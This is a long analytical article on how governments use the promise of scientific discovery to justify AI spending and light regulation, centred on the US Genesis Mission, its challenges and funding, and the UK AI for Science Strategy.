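# Scientific breakthroughs as a rationale in government AI strategies and funding programs

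## What does it mean to justify AI policy by scientific breakthroughs?

Since 2024 governments have increasingly justified public spending on artificial intelligence (AI), and sometimes light regulation of it, by the scientific discoveries they expect it to bring. In a prominent American case, President Donald Trump signed an executive order on November 24, 2025, creating the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy (DOE) program to speed up research with AI. The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", the wartime atomic bomb project in which the DOE and its national laboratories have roots. The order directs the DOE to join federal supercomputers, research data and AI models into one platform, and promises that this will bring faster discovery, stronger national security, "energy dominance", more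 productive workers and a better return on research spending. On the same day the Department of Energy (2025) set a target of doubling the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade.

AI for science means using AI to do or speed up scientific research, and the term also covers the public programs that fund this work. The science rationale is the argument that a government should fund, host or lightly regulate AI because of the discoveries it will bring. The argument is widespread. *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (2025) found scientific leadership among the objectives of 90% of the national AI strategies it covered, just behind economic competitiveness at 95%. This is a loose measure of the rationale, since scientific leadership can also mean leading in AI research itself. Counting mentions also doesn't show what a government uses the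 promise of discovery to justify, or how much of its case depends on that promise.

### Research spending, AI spending and light regulation

The most modest use of the rationale is to justify spending on research that uses AI. The UK government's *AI for Science Strategy* (2025) directs up to £137 million to datasets, computing, training and automated laboratories, with five priority fields that include fusion energy and medical research. The main premise, which scientists can test in each field, is that spending this money on AI will speed up work more than spending it another way.

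Governments and companies can also invoke discovery to justify spending on AI in general, such as on data centres, chips, energy supply and support for AI firms. This assumes that the discoveries depend on the general build-out and would not come as readily from tools made for a particular science. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology*, a critique of the industry, describes this argument as applied to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that would match people at almost all cognitive tasks. AGI's promoters expect it to solve the hardest problems, and they use those future solutions to justify both the investment and the harms along the way. The institute cites Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who argued that people are not organised to solve climate change and that AGI has the best chance of doing so, which makes the climate damage from more data centres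 worth accepting. The institute objects that earlier promoters of technical fixes at least had to show how the technology would solve the problem. This is an opponent's summary, but the objection is fair, because the argument needs to explain how larger data centres would lead to less warming.

The case for regulating AI companies lightly rests on a different premise, that rules would delay discoveries and that the delay would do more harm than the rules prevent. Demsas (2026), in *Do we need to build God to cure cancer?*, asked whether a cure for cancer would make everything else about AI worth it, and whether anyone would want to live with an AI powerful enough to find one. The Genesis order sets up a research platform without changing the rules for AI companies, so it does not make this trade-off. The law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *Executive Order Establishes “Genesis Mission” to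 Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* that the order came out while the technology industry was preparing for a separate order to limit regulation by the states.

People easily conflate these uses. *The Silicon Illusion*, published in Tech Policy Press, complained that even friendly reviews of *The AI Con*, a book hostile to the industry, cited AI's promise in research as a reason to develop the technology at all. But a success in one use is weak evidence for the others. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, is a strong argument for funding research that uses AI, but it does not show that a country needs more capacity for chatbots or that safety rules for chatbots would have held AlphaFold back.

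### How a frame can matter when every statement in it is true

Scholars of politics and communication call this kind of selective emphasis framing. In *Framing*, Entman (1993) wrote that to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient", that is, more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. The selection promotes a particular definition of a problem, an account of its causes, a moral judgment or a remedy. A text need not do all four. The Genesis order defines a problem (a race for global dominance in AI, and a set of hard national challenges), praises discovery as the driver of American prosperity since the founding, and prescribes a remedy at length. But it says almost nothing about causes, and never explains what makes American research too slow or whether a shortage of AI has much to do with it.

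Entman illustrates the power of frames mainly with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to choose between two programs against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. The first would save 200 people for certain. The second had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and would otherwise save no one. Seventy-two percent chose the first program, but only 22% chose it when the experimenters described it, just as accurately, as one under which 400 people would die. Druckman (2001) gives a political example, in which opinions about a Ku Klux Klan rally can depend on whether it is presented as a question of free speech or of public safety.

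AI policy looks more like the rally example than the disease example. The two descriptions of the disease program state the same fact in different words, whereas a hope for new drugs and a fear of new weapons concern different facts about one technology, and a government chooses which to present. Entman argues that drawing attention to some aspects of a subject draws it away from others, so a text's omissions can guide its audience as much as its contents do. Scientific American supplied context missing from the Genesis order, which came after massive cuts to federal research grants and set no defined budget. The omission doesn't make anything in the order false, but someone who reads only the order will wonder how much AI can speed up research, and will probably not wonder whether restoring the grants would do more. Research funding came up again a year later, when Zhang (2026) reported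 in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* that the mission's leader, Darío Gil, was disputing reports that his office was diverting research funds to the mission.

The choice of historical comparison also affects how a policy is understood. The Genesis Mission has been compared to the Manhattan Project, which brings to mind a war and a weapon. The White House's *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025), released on the day of the order, named the Apollo program as the inspiration for the same mission. Apollo landed people on the Moon and is associated with a feat of engineering watched around the world.

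Entman warned that a frame's presence in a text does not guarantee that it influences the audience. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of research on AI sovereignty, concluded that policy texts reveal governments' intentions more reliably than implementation. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026), which studied the strategies of thirteen African countries and the African Union, cautioned that public framing can shape an agenda without matching what happens in practice. To find out what effect a frame had, researchers also have to look at budgets, staff and rules.

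### Lead, supporting and illustrative reasons

A reader can judge how much weight a policy document gives to science by checking whether its main recommendation would still be justified if every passage about scientific discovery were removed.

| Weight of the science rationale | Test |
|---|---|
| Lead reason | Without the science passages, the main recommendation falls. |
| Supporting reason | The main recommendation still stands, but it has lost one of several arguments. |
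| Illustrative reason | The main recommendation stands as firmly as before, because science was only an example. |

Science is clearly the lead reason in the UK's *AI for Science Strategy*, because none of its recommendations would make sense without it. Science would be a supporting reason in a plan for national data centres that also argued from jobs and better public services. It would be illustrative if a minister mentioned a Nobel Prize for protein research while recommending chatbots for tax offices.

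Genesis is harder to classify. By the test, science is its lead reason, because a research platform would have no purpose without research. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) seems to disagree, since it treats the mission as more a geopolitical decision than a scientific one, with priorities that come from national security and industrial competition. Both readings can be right, because the test applies to the argument in a document and not to the motive behind it, and a government can want discoveries chiefly to stay ahead of China. Long documents are also hard to grade, since science may be the main argument in one chapter and only decoration in the next. The grade then depends on which recommendation counts as the main one, and reasonable readers will sometimes differ on that.

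### The kinds of AI that governments are buying

Official labels do not always make clear what sort of AI a program pays for. By October 2026, the Department of Energy was describing its Genesis projects as "Super Intelligence" for science. Its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026) applies that label to both tools for designing enzymes and a platform for running particle accelerators, which plainer terms distinguish better.

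A narrow system is an AI model for one kind of task, such as the enzyme-design tools that a team led by the University of Washington will build. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task. For example, GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025 and used in its chatbot ChatGPT, can write software, summarise a contract and answer chemistry questions. The border between the two is open to dispute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts AlphaFold 3 as general-purpose because scientists can adapt models of this type to many tasks with biological molecules. For judging where public money goes, it is more useful to call such a model narrow, because it cannot draft a law or break into a computer network, however many uses biologists find for it.

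A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data and then adapted to many uses, within one science or across fields. Some foundation models are narrow, such as MACE, a model of molecules and materials. A Cambridge team developed MACE with computing time from a 2025 government call for what the UK government describes as "narrow models". The "domain-specific foundation models" in the Genesis order are also narrow, while GPT-5 works across fields.

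An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out actions towards a goal with little human direction. Claude Code, which the AI company Anthropic launched in 2025, is an agent that writes, runs and corrects software. Agents for science can propose hypotheses, design experiments and analyse results. In an autonomous laboratory, AI chooses experiments, robots run them and the results guide the next choice. The UK strategy describes the Materials Innovation Factory in Liverpool as the most advanced in Europe. In an earlier demonstration, a mobile robot there ran 688 experiments in eight days and found a new catalyst without human intervention.

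All of this needs compute, the computing power used to train or run AI. Researchers measure the compute used to train a model in arithmetic operations, while public computing centres usually allocate it in hours on graphics processors, the chips that do most AI work. Under the UK strategy, projects that serve a national science mission can apply for up to 1.4 million processor-hours over two weeks, about 80% of the available capacity.

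Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro were frontier models in late 2025, but newer models have since overtaken them. Frontier risk is the danger of large-scale harm from frontier AI through misuse, loss of human control or serious accidents. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out, through testing, that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

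### The question of attention

AI companies came to worry about biological weapons because their models were getting better at science, and governments hope those same abilities will produce drugs and materials. A government that promotes AI for science therefore has a reason to examine the risks of frontier models more closely, but also a motive to ignore them, since they complicate the case for moving fast. Did the promise of discovery lead governments to devote less money, staff, testing and law to these risks than they otherwise would have?

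Framing theory makes this plausible, but one concern does not always displace another. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested a related fear, that talk of AI catastrophe makes people care less about the harms AI does today. In three online experiments with 10,800 participants, they showed people headlines about catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. Headlines about catastrophe raised concern about catastrophe and did not lower concern about present harms. But the finding is about individual readers, who can worry about two problems more easily than a ministry can fund work on both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that the experiments do not establish what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention. Answering the question for governments requires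 comparing what they did about frontier risk before and after they adopted the science rationale, while accounting for other changes in those years, including a new administration in Washington and sharper rivalry with China.

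## How did scientific discovery become a standard argument for AI spending?

Scientists at the US national laboratories were already asking for a large AI research program when AlphaFold became well known in late 2020. AlphaFold gave them an example simple enough to explain to a minister in one sentence. Over the next four years, government science advisers, Google DeepMind and a British think tank used successes like this to make a general case for public spending, and in 2025 governments included that argument in their AI strategies.

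### AlphaFold and the data behind it

Proteins are chains of small molecules called amino acids. Each chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply, but finding the shape by experiment is slow. *A new golden age of discovery*, a Google DeepMind essay (Griffin, Wallace and colleagues, 2024), estimated that a single X-ray crystallography experiment can take years and cost about $100,000. AlphaFold predicts the shape from the order of the amino acids, often within minutes.

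It learned to do this from the Protein Data Bank, an open archive that dates from 1971. By 2020, researchers had deposited 172,816 experimentally determined structures, according to the UK government. At $100,000 each, those experiments would have cost about $17 billion. The data were also unusually clean, because journals made deposit a condition of publication and the archive's curators set common standards. Biologists had an agreed way to measure progress too. Since 1994, research groups have competed in CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) to predict structures that experimenters have found but not yet released.

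In 2021 DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute published predicted structures for 365,000 proteins. Their database now covers more than 200 million, over a thousand times as many as the Protein Data Bank held in 2020. Researchers still need experiments to confirm the predictions. In October 2024 Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind won a share of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for predicting protein structures. The rest went to David Baker for designing new proteins.

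Policy papers have drawn several lessons from AlphaFold. Tony Blair and William Hague open the Tony Blair Institute's *A New National Purpose* (2025) by citing it as proof that AI can do in minutes what once took years. The paper then recommends public laboratories organised like DeepMind. The UK government puts more weight on the data and calls the Protein Data Bank the "unsung hero" of the breakthrough. Its *AI for Science Strategy* cautions that AlphaFold "remains a singular achievement" and that materials science, fluid dynamics and neuroscience have no equivalent because they lack a comparable dataset.

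There are partial exceptions. DeepMind and a Swiss university taught an AI system to control the plasma in a fusion reactor by training it on a fast simulator, which made up for the shortage of real data. In materials science, DeepMind used a public database to predict 2.2 million new crystals, and simulations suggest that 380,000 of them are stable. But nobody has yet made or found a use for most of those, so the government's caution still looks right. AlphaFold is good evidence for what AI can do in a field that has spent decades collecting the right data, but weaker evidence for other fields unless someone pays for the data first.

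### The groundwork in Washington

The DOE runs 17 national laboratories and some of the world's fastest supercomputers, so it had the means to pursue AI for science and an interest in promoting it. In 2019 its laboratories gathered more than a thousand scientists at a series of meetings. The report that followed, *AI for Science* (2020), set out a research agenda for the coming decade and included the reliability of AI models among the problems to solve. A second report in 2023 added energy and national security to the case.

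In May 2024 the department turned these plans into a proposal called Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology, or FASST. Axios' *DOE aims to move "FASST" on AI with sweeping new initiative* (2024) quoted the deputy energy secretary, David Turk, asking his audience to imagine a model like ChatGPT that "speaks physics and chemistry". The comparison used the fame of a general-purpose chatbot to promote models for particular sciences, which AIP's *‘AI for Science’ Initiative at DOE Gains Traction* (2024) described more plainly as AI models tailored to scientific uses.

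The Department of Energy's *DOE Announces Roadmap for New Initiative for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) followed in July. Under the plan, the department would prepare its laboratories' data for AI, build more efficient supercomputers, train foundation models and apply them to problems such as batteries and fusion. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, listed "safe, secure, and trustworthy" models among the plan's four pillars. The department also promised to use its new computers to study how large AI systems behave, which made AI risk another argument for giving it more computing power.

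Congress never provided money on the scale proposed. The plan depended on a Senate bill that would have authorised $2.4 billion a year for five years, as Dabbs (2024) pointed out in *DOE proposes AI to accelerate energy research*. In December the Department of Energy was still collecting opinions through its *Notice of Request for Information (RFI) on Frontiers in AI for Science* (2024). Much of the plan's design returned a year later in the Genesis Mission.

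In a separate American proposal, a federal task force recommended a shared National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), costing about $500 million a year for six years, because university researchers could not afford the computers and models that big companies used. The National Science Foundation launched a small two-year pilot in January 2024, without dedicated funds from Congress. NAIRR's supporters wanted more researchers to be able to study AI itself, as well as use it in other sciences. They also argued for it on safety grounds, since outside researchers can't examine the weaknesses of large models they can't use.

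The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel of senior scientists and executives, brought these strands together. President Joe Biden had asked for its advice in his October 2023 executive order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. PCAST's *Supercharging Research* (2024) covered seven areas of science, from new materials to the study of human behaviour. The council recommended that the government:

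- expand the NAIRR pilot to full size and fund it;
- give approved researchers secure access to more federal data;
- support joint research by universities, companies and government laboratories;
- ask researchers who use AI to plan for its risks from the start of a project;
- encourage experiments with AI assistance in scientific work.

In May the White House (2024) held one event to mark both the report and the first NAIRR awards.

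PCAST discussed risk at some length, but mostly the risk of bad science: biased data, results that nobody could reproduce, and fabricated data entering later research. It also mentioned malicious use, and wrote that some work, such as experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, would need closer monitoring and regulation. It left national security and critical infrastructure to other reports under Biden's order. That division was sensible, provided that someone wrote the other reports and people read them together.

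The council also wanted human scientists to stay in charge, and judged generative AI far too unreliable to run without human oversight. McKenzie (2024), in *PCAST Backs Use of AI to Accelerate Scientific Research*, highlighted PCAST's message that AI should support researchers, not replace them. This part of the advice dated quickly, as nineteen months later the UK government was describing AI agents that could do core parts of a scientist's work without direct human input.

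### Advice in Brussels and London

The EU's Scientific Advice Mechanism, through which senior scientists advise the European Commission, reached similar conclusions in April 2024. It recommended a distributed European institute to provide researchers with computing power, data and training, and a council to fund AI in science. Its concerns included opaque models, results that others cannot reproduce, and public research's dependence on a few large companies. The proposed institute was similar to what became RAISE.

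The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, published *Science in the Age of AI* in May. The report called for wider access to computing and AI tools, open methods that let other scientists check results, and scientists who are better able to oversee the systems they use. It treated AI safety, including the risk that someone would use a scientific tool to cause harm, mainly as part of research ethics.

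These advisers were scientists advising on science, and they typically asked for shared computers and better data. None of them used discovery as an argument against regulation. They said little about loss of human control over AI, which was outside the question they were answering.

### Google DeepMind and the Tony Blair Institute

By the time Griffin and colleagues published their essay in November 2024, official bodies had already made most of the case. Griffin and colleagues acknowledged this and linked to the DOE's FASST page, the EU advice and the Royal Society report. But they complained that no country had a comprehensive strategy, and said they hoped to inform one.

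They also argued that science is slowing down because each breakthrough takes more people than the last, an explanation that the later Genesis order did not include. The American scientific workforce has grown more than sevenfold in half a century without a matching rise in progress. Researchers have more literature to master, more complex experiments to run and more possible solutions to search through. AI handles scale and complexity well, so it should relieve these bottlenecks. This reasoning turned a collection of promising examples into an economic argument, since governments worried about weak growth could now treat research productivity as part of the remedy. The argument is weakest where it assumes that faster research tasks lead to faster progress, because a drug still has to go through clinical trials however quickly a computer identifies it.

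The essay's four proposals were a global call for scientific problems suited to AI, a network of bodies to survey and improve scientific data, AI training for scientists, and more research on how science works. The essay also discussed risks to creativity, reliability, understanding, fairness and the environment, and argued that AI could do more good than harm in each area. A shorter passage on biosecurity recommended testing whether models give people dangerous capabilities, instead of relying on lists of forbidden knowledge.

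DeepMind has an obvious commercial interest in this argument, because its owner, Google, sells AI models and cloud computing, and its sister company Isomorphic Labs designs drugs with AI. The essay acknowledges that it was written from the perspective of a private laboratory. Much of what it asks for, especially open data, would help academics at least as much as Google. But none of its four proposals would require companies to open their own models, although PCAST had named proprietary models as an obstacle to research. The essay also shows how eager people were for evidence. A May 2025 update removed a reference to a discredited study of AI in materials science and admitted that the warning signs had been missed.

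The Tony Blair Institute published its paper in February 2025. The institute's largest known donor is the foundation of Larry Ellison, a co-founder of Oracle, which rents out data-centre capacity for AI. The paper asked the British government for a detailed plan on AI for science, with new datasets, cheaper visas, automated laboratories and a reformed funding agency. It was more open about the dangers than DeepMind's paper. It said that tools for designing medicines could also help to create chemical weapons or engineered pathogens, and it supported the work of AISI, the UK institute that tests frontier AI. But it criticised £31 million of public spending on "responsible AI" for doing little to help practical adoption.

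In arguing for urgency, Blair and Hague mistakenly wrote that the United States had "committed" $12 billion to FASST in 2024. The Utility Dive article behind the claim reported only that a bill would authorise the money. They were therefore using a failed American request to justify British spending. A year earlier, PCAST had made the opposite comparison, pointing to Britain's £300 million AI Research Resource while asking for more money in Washington. Advisers in each country could present the other as ahead, which made the argument persuasive in both places regardless of what either government had spent.

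### How much of this reached the UK government?

The UK's *AI for Science Strategy* came out a year after the DeepMind essay, and several of its ideas are similar to those in the two outside papers.

| Idea | Outside paper | UK strategy, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| "AI-shaped" problems | Griffin and colleagues want scientists to identify the most important ones. | New researchers should learn to identify and solve them. |
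| Competitions like CASP | Griffin and colleagues call CASP a gold standard. | Officials will support "CASP-style" benchmarks in other fields. |
| Old fusion data | Griffin and colleagues regret that scientists cannot use decades of it. | The government counts Britain's fusion records among the old data worth exploiting. |
| AI as basic training | Griffin and colleagues would teach it as widely as statistics. | AI should become a core part of training, "akin to statistics". |
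| "Dark data", such as failed experiments | The Tony Blair Institute wants all new publicly funded research data in digital form from 2030. | Pilots will collect some of it, and public laboratories should store all useful data by 2030. |
| Automated laboratories | The Tony Blair Institute wants special zones for them. | The government will invite proposals to build or expand them. |

The only documented link in the text is a footnote citing DeepMind's essay in support of a general statement that AI could transform scientific productivity. The government does not credit the essay with any proposal in the table, and it does not cite the Tony Blair Institute at all. The footnote makes it likely that officials knew the essay, and the phrase "AI-shaped" is unusual enough to suggest some borrowing. The other matches are weaker evidence, because CASP is the obvious precedent for anyone who wants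 another AlphaFold, and scientists were talking about dark data long before either paper. The two plans for 2030 also differ in scope, since the institute wanted a rule for all publicly funded research and the government set a goal for facilities owned by its main funding agency.

Personal connections give a little more reason to suspect influence. DeepMind's essay thanked Matt Clifford for an interview or comments on the draft, and Clifford led the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, which appeared two months later. The Tony Blair Institute thanked two of the essay's authors and expressly adopted their idea of surveying the state of scientific data, so the company's influence on the think tank is documented. Between either of them and the government, the public record shows contact and similar ideas, but not who persuaded whom.

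Influence also ran in the other direction, partly through official channels. Four of the ten members of PCAST's working group on AI came from Nvidia, Microsoft, AMD and Google Cloud. James Manyika, a senior Google executive, was vice chair of a committee that advised the US president on AI from 2022 to 2025, according to the biography in *Introductory Notes* (Manyika, 2026). In November 2024 DeepMind and the Royal Society hosted a forum in London for scientists, companies and policymakers, where Manyika gave the opening address (published in Manyika, *A new era of discovery*). With so many of the same people involved, similar arguments in their papers are to be expected. The science rationale was a shared product of laboratories, academies and companies, and it would probably have reached governments without DeepMind's essay, though perhaps with less emphasis on AlphaFold.

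### From science advice to national strategy

In 2024 this argument came mostly from advisers, who did not control the money they were asking for. In 2025 it moved into official government documents. In January, Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan referred to AI for science, and in July the US AI Action Plan called for investment in it. The European Commission published a strategy for AI in science in October. In November the EU began the RAISE pilot and Britain published its own strategy for AI in science. Trump signed the Genesis order four days after Britain's strategy came out.

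The policy context for the discovery argument also changed. PCAST had written about discovery because an executive order on safe AI required it to, and other officials reported on AI's dangers under the same order. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and the Genesis Mission had a separate order. In Britain, funding for the science strategy came from the £2 billion set aside for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, so the case for AI in research became part of a larger plan for AI and economic growth.

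## What is the US Genesis Mission, and where does its money come from?

Executive Order 14363, which created the Genesis Mission, required the DOE to build a research platform and draw up a list of national problems, and set a series of deadlines, but provided no money. The DOE has since paid for the mission mostly from science budgets that Congress had already approved, so arguments about Genesis quickly turn to research cuts.

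### What the order requires

The White House gives four reasons for the mission: discovery, rivalry over AI, energy, and national security. The case for discovery is that AI trained on the government's scientific data from decades of public research should let scientists test more ideas and get more from each dollar. Although rivalry is one of the reasons, the order does not name a rival country. It explains energy and national security less, but many of the topics the mission later took up fall under them, because the DOE also supports energy technology and maintains the country's nuclear weapons.

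The order makes the energy secretary responsible for building and running the platform, and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, responsible for bringing in other agencies. Darío Gil, the DOE's under secretary for science and a former research executive at IBM, leads the mission day to day.

The order's name for the platform is the American Science and Security Platform. It has six components:

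- computing power, from the national laboratories' supercomputers and from secure cloud services;
- AI frameworks, including agents that search through possible designs, assess experiments and automate routine steps;
- computational tools, such as simulations and programs that optimise a design;
- foundation models for particular sciences;
- secure access to federal, company-owned, open and computer-generated data;
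- equipment for experiments and manufacturing that AI can direct.

These parts are supposed to form a cycle, which the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI* (2025) calls a "closed-loop AI experimentation platform". In a search for a better magnet, for example, a foundation model trained on materials data would propose alloys, a simulation would discard the weak candidates, and a robotic laboratory would make and test the rest. The results, including the failures, would then be added to the data to improve the next round of proposals. The physical experiment is often the slowest step and limits the speed of the whole cycle, so the robots matter as much as the supercomputers.

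Most researchers will encounter the mission through the American Science Cloud, a shared service for data and AI models. GovCIO Media's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research* described its launch in the summer of 2026 as central to the mission's expansion. It also quoted the federal chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, whose ambition is much larger than a few hundred research projects. He expects that "any federally funded researcher will have AI in the loop" in the years to come.

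### Which deadlines did the department meet?

The order counts its deadlines from November 24, 2025.

| Deadline | Task | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days (January 23, 2026) | Send the science adviser a list of at least 20 challenges | The DOE published 26 challenges on February 12 |
| 90 days (February 22) | Identify the computing, storage and networks available | The order required no public report |
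| 120 days (March 24) | Choose the first datasets and models, and plan how to add more | The order required no public report |
| 240 days (July 22) | Review laboratories and factories where AI could direct robots | The order required no public report |
| 270 days (August 21) | Try to demonstrate a working platform on at least one challenge | The DOE demonstrated the platform in July |

The last deadline was the most important, and the DOE met it about a month early, at a summit in Washington. CDO Magazine reported that users would be able to access AI models, simulation agents and laboratory data through the platform, and connect their own tools. But the order had called for only an "initial operating capability" on a single challenge, and only if funds allowed.

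It is harder to tell whether the DOE met the 60-day deadline. It may have sent its list to Kratsios on time, but the list did not become public until almost three weeks after the deadline, as Zhang (2026) reported in *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission*. Kratsios then had 30 days to add problems from other agencies, so if the DOE was on time, the expanded list was due by late February. The White House did not announce it until July 22. There is little public evidence about whether the three middle deadlines were met. As those dates approached, an official promised to deliver the order's goals "on an ongoing basis", according to FedScoop's *Energy official says agency will deliver Genesis Mission goals*, which is a looser commitment than the order's deadlines.

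The order also requires a yearly report to the president on the platform, its users and any "measurable scientific advances". The first was due on November 24, 2026, but the order does not require the DOE to publish it.

### The national challenges

The mission's research topics are called National Science and Technology Challenges. The first 26 came from the DOE and were closely related to its work on energy, physics and nuclear weapons. In July 2026 the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) added problems from other agencies, particularly in medicine, and by November there were 33 in total.

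One of the medical challenges is to find cures for childhood cancers. The Department of Health and Human Services will contribute patient data, clinical expertise and a national network of cancer centres. The DOE will use its supercomputers to train models on the data across hundreds of rare types of cancer. Pooling the data makes sense because a single hospital may see very few cases of each type.

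In basic science, NASA and the DOE plan to search more than 150 petabytes (150 million gigabytes) of existing observations from telescopes, spacecraft and satellites. They would use AI agents and models that account for the laws of physics to look for discoveries that astronomers and Earth scientists have missed.

A third challenge is to use simulations combined with AI agents to design, test and certify parts for conventional and nuclear weapons faster, including large metal castings. The Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense, will work on this with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the DOE that looks after nuclear warheads.

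Science is the lead reason in the order, but it carries less weight in the program that followed. *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, sorts the original 26 challenges by purpose. Eight aim at basic science, seven at cutting costs, six at national security, and the remaining five concern manufacturing, data centres and old nuclear records. Science is only a supporting reason for that first list as a whole, because many of the projects would be useful without leading to a discovery, such as software that halves the paperwork at a nuclear site. The medical topics added in July moved the mission back towards research.

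### Are there too many goals?

IFP supports the mission but thinks the DOE is trying to do too much. It points out that the Manhattan Project had one goal, while the Genesis Mission has 26. The DOE is also trying both to build a shared platform for all scientists and to solve particular problems at particular laboratories, which are different jobs. IFP wants the department to choose a handful of outcomes, set numerical targets for them, and use them to persuade Congress to fund the mission.

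IFP's summary of the challenges gives numerical targets for only some of them. The nuclear energy challenge aims to build reactors at least twice as fast and cut operating costs by more than half. The electricity grid challenge aims to make decisions 20 to 100 times faster and improve cost and reliability by at least 10%. Another challenge aims to halve the time that nuclear facilities spend on planning and documents. None of the eight basic-science challenges has a numerical target in the summary, so the DOE can measure success most easily on the challenges that have least to do with discovery.

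The order is partly to blame, because it required at least 20 challenges. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges Team* also describes the challenges as "stress tests" for the platform, which should shorten the time to a solution from years to months. This gives the department a reason to want variety, since a platform that works for both particle physics and power grids has passed a harder test than one that works for a single field. But wanting many challenges doesn't excuse vague ones.

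Gil has offered a few targets that outsiders could check. Axios' *What's next for the Genesis Mission* (2026) listed quantum computers that correct their own errors by 2028, commercially viable fusion plants in the 2030s and 100,000 trained scientists and engineers within a decade. Private companies are also pursuing the first two, so meeting those targets would not show that Genesis was responsible.

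IFP also explains why it would be difficult to narrow the list, which ultimately grew. Each national laboratory specialises in different problems and has members of Congress who care about it, so the DOE would lose some support with every challenge it dropped.

### Where the money comes from

The sums announced for Genesis are large, but most of the money is not new. Without a new appropriation from Congress, an agency can relabel work it was already paying for or redirect money from something else. Only the first sum in the table was clearly additional.

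| Date | Sum | Purpose | Was it new money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | $265 million | AI work at the DOE, including $115 million for the NNSA | Yes, but Congress approved it before the mission existed |
| December 2025 | Over $320 million | First awards, mostly to national laboratories | Partly: some came from the July law and some from ordinary DOE budgets |
| March 2026 | $293 million | Call for research projects on 21 topics | No: DOE funds from current and earlier years |
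| Spring 2026 | $1.2 billion | Request for AI supercomputers and quantum computing in 2027 | No: the money would have come from hydrogen projects, and Congress has not agreed |
| July 2026 | Over $5 billion | Commitments from more than 15 agencies | No: it came from the agencies' own resources |
| October 2026 | $159 million | Twelve larger research awards | Apparently not: they followed from the March call |
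| November 2026 | Up to $468 million | Senate proposal for 2027 | Undecided |

Adding these figures together would count some money twice. The December awards, for example, used some of the July 2025 money, and the $5 billion may include sums that the DOE had already announced.

The $265 million came from the tax and spending law that Trump signed in July 2025. The chair of the House Science Committee credited it with "helping to kickstart Genesis", as Zhang (2025) reported in *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*. Zhang also found that some of the competitions behind the December awards had opened in 2024, when the DOE was still promoting FASST, its earlier plan for AI in science. The DOE attributed the money to the 2025 law and "other DOE appropriations" in its announcement, which insideHPC reproduced in *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science* (2025).

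Individual fields also show signs of relabelling. In *DOE Office of Nuclear Physics Update*, a February 2026 overview for researchers, Sharon Stephenson, a DOE official responsible for physics research, presented AI work in nuclear physics under the heading that it "supports the Genesis Mission" (Stephenson 2026). Yet the office had funded such work through earlier competitions, and the current call for proposals had opened in September 2025, two months before Trump signed the order. Relabelling does not harm the research, and a common platform may make it more useful, but relabelling makes the mission's size a poor guide to how much extra work the government is paying for.

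#### The research awards

The March call, the mission's main competition for outside researchers, offered two sizes of award. Phase I projects receive $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months, enough to try out an idea. *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu, 2026) reports that Phase II projects were to receive $6 million to $15 million over three years. The slides in *DOE Office of High Energy & Nuclear Physics Report* (Stephenson, 2026) list the source of the money as "prior and current fiscal year funds".

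The Department of Energy (DOE) received more than 5,000 submissions in six weeks, at least twice as many as for any comparable DOE call. The figure seems to include both full applications and letters of intent for the larger awards. On July 22 the DOE chose 278 projects. Its *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026) shows that universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profit organisations four. The largest is a $60 million nuclear energy project, four times the advertised maximum. Selection only opened negotiations, and the DOE kept the right to withdraw before paying anything.

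On October 8 the Department of Energy added 12 Phase II projects, worth $159 million in total, and six Phase I projects. The department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) put the first-year cohort at 297 projects, one more than the combined total from the two announcements. One of the new projects, at the University of California San Diego, will expand a database of structures of RNA, a chain molecule related to DNA, fivefold so that AI models can learn from it. The project follows the lesson of AlphaFold that good data have to come first.

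The awards will probably cost more than the original $293 million. The July list contains the $60 million project and 277 other awards of at least $500,000 each. Adding the October awards brings the minimum total to about $360 million. The larger projects run for three years, so future budgets may have to cover some of the difference.

#### The $5 billion and the 2027 budget

The commitments that Kratsios announced in July are the largest federal sum and the least clear. They cover research awards, funding opportunities, datasets and research facilities, and the White House gave no breakdown. Kratsios told a House committee that the money would come from the National Science Foundation (NSF), NASA and other agencies, according to Scientific American's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*. So the figure reflects how much of their existing resources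 agencies intend to devote to AI for science, and gives little indication of whether the government will spend more on science in total.

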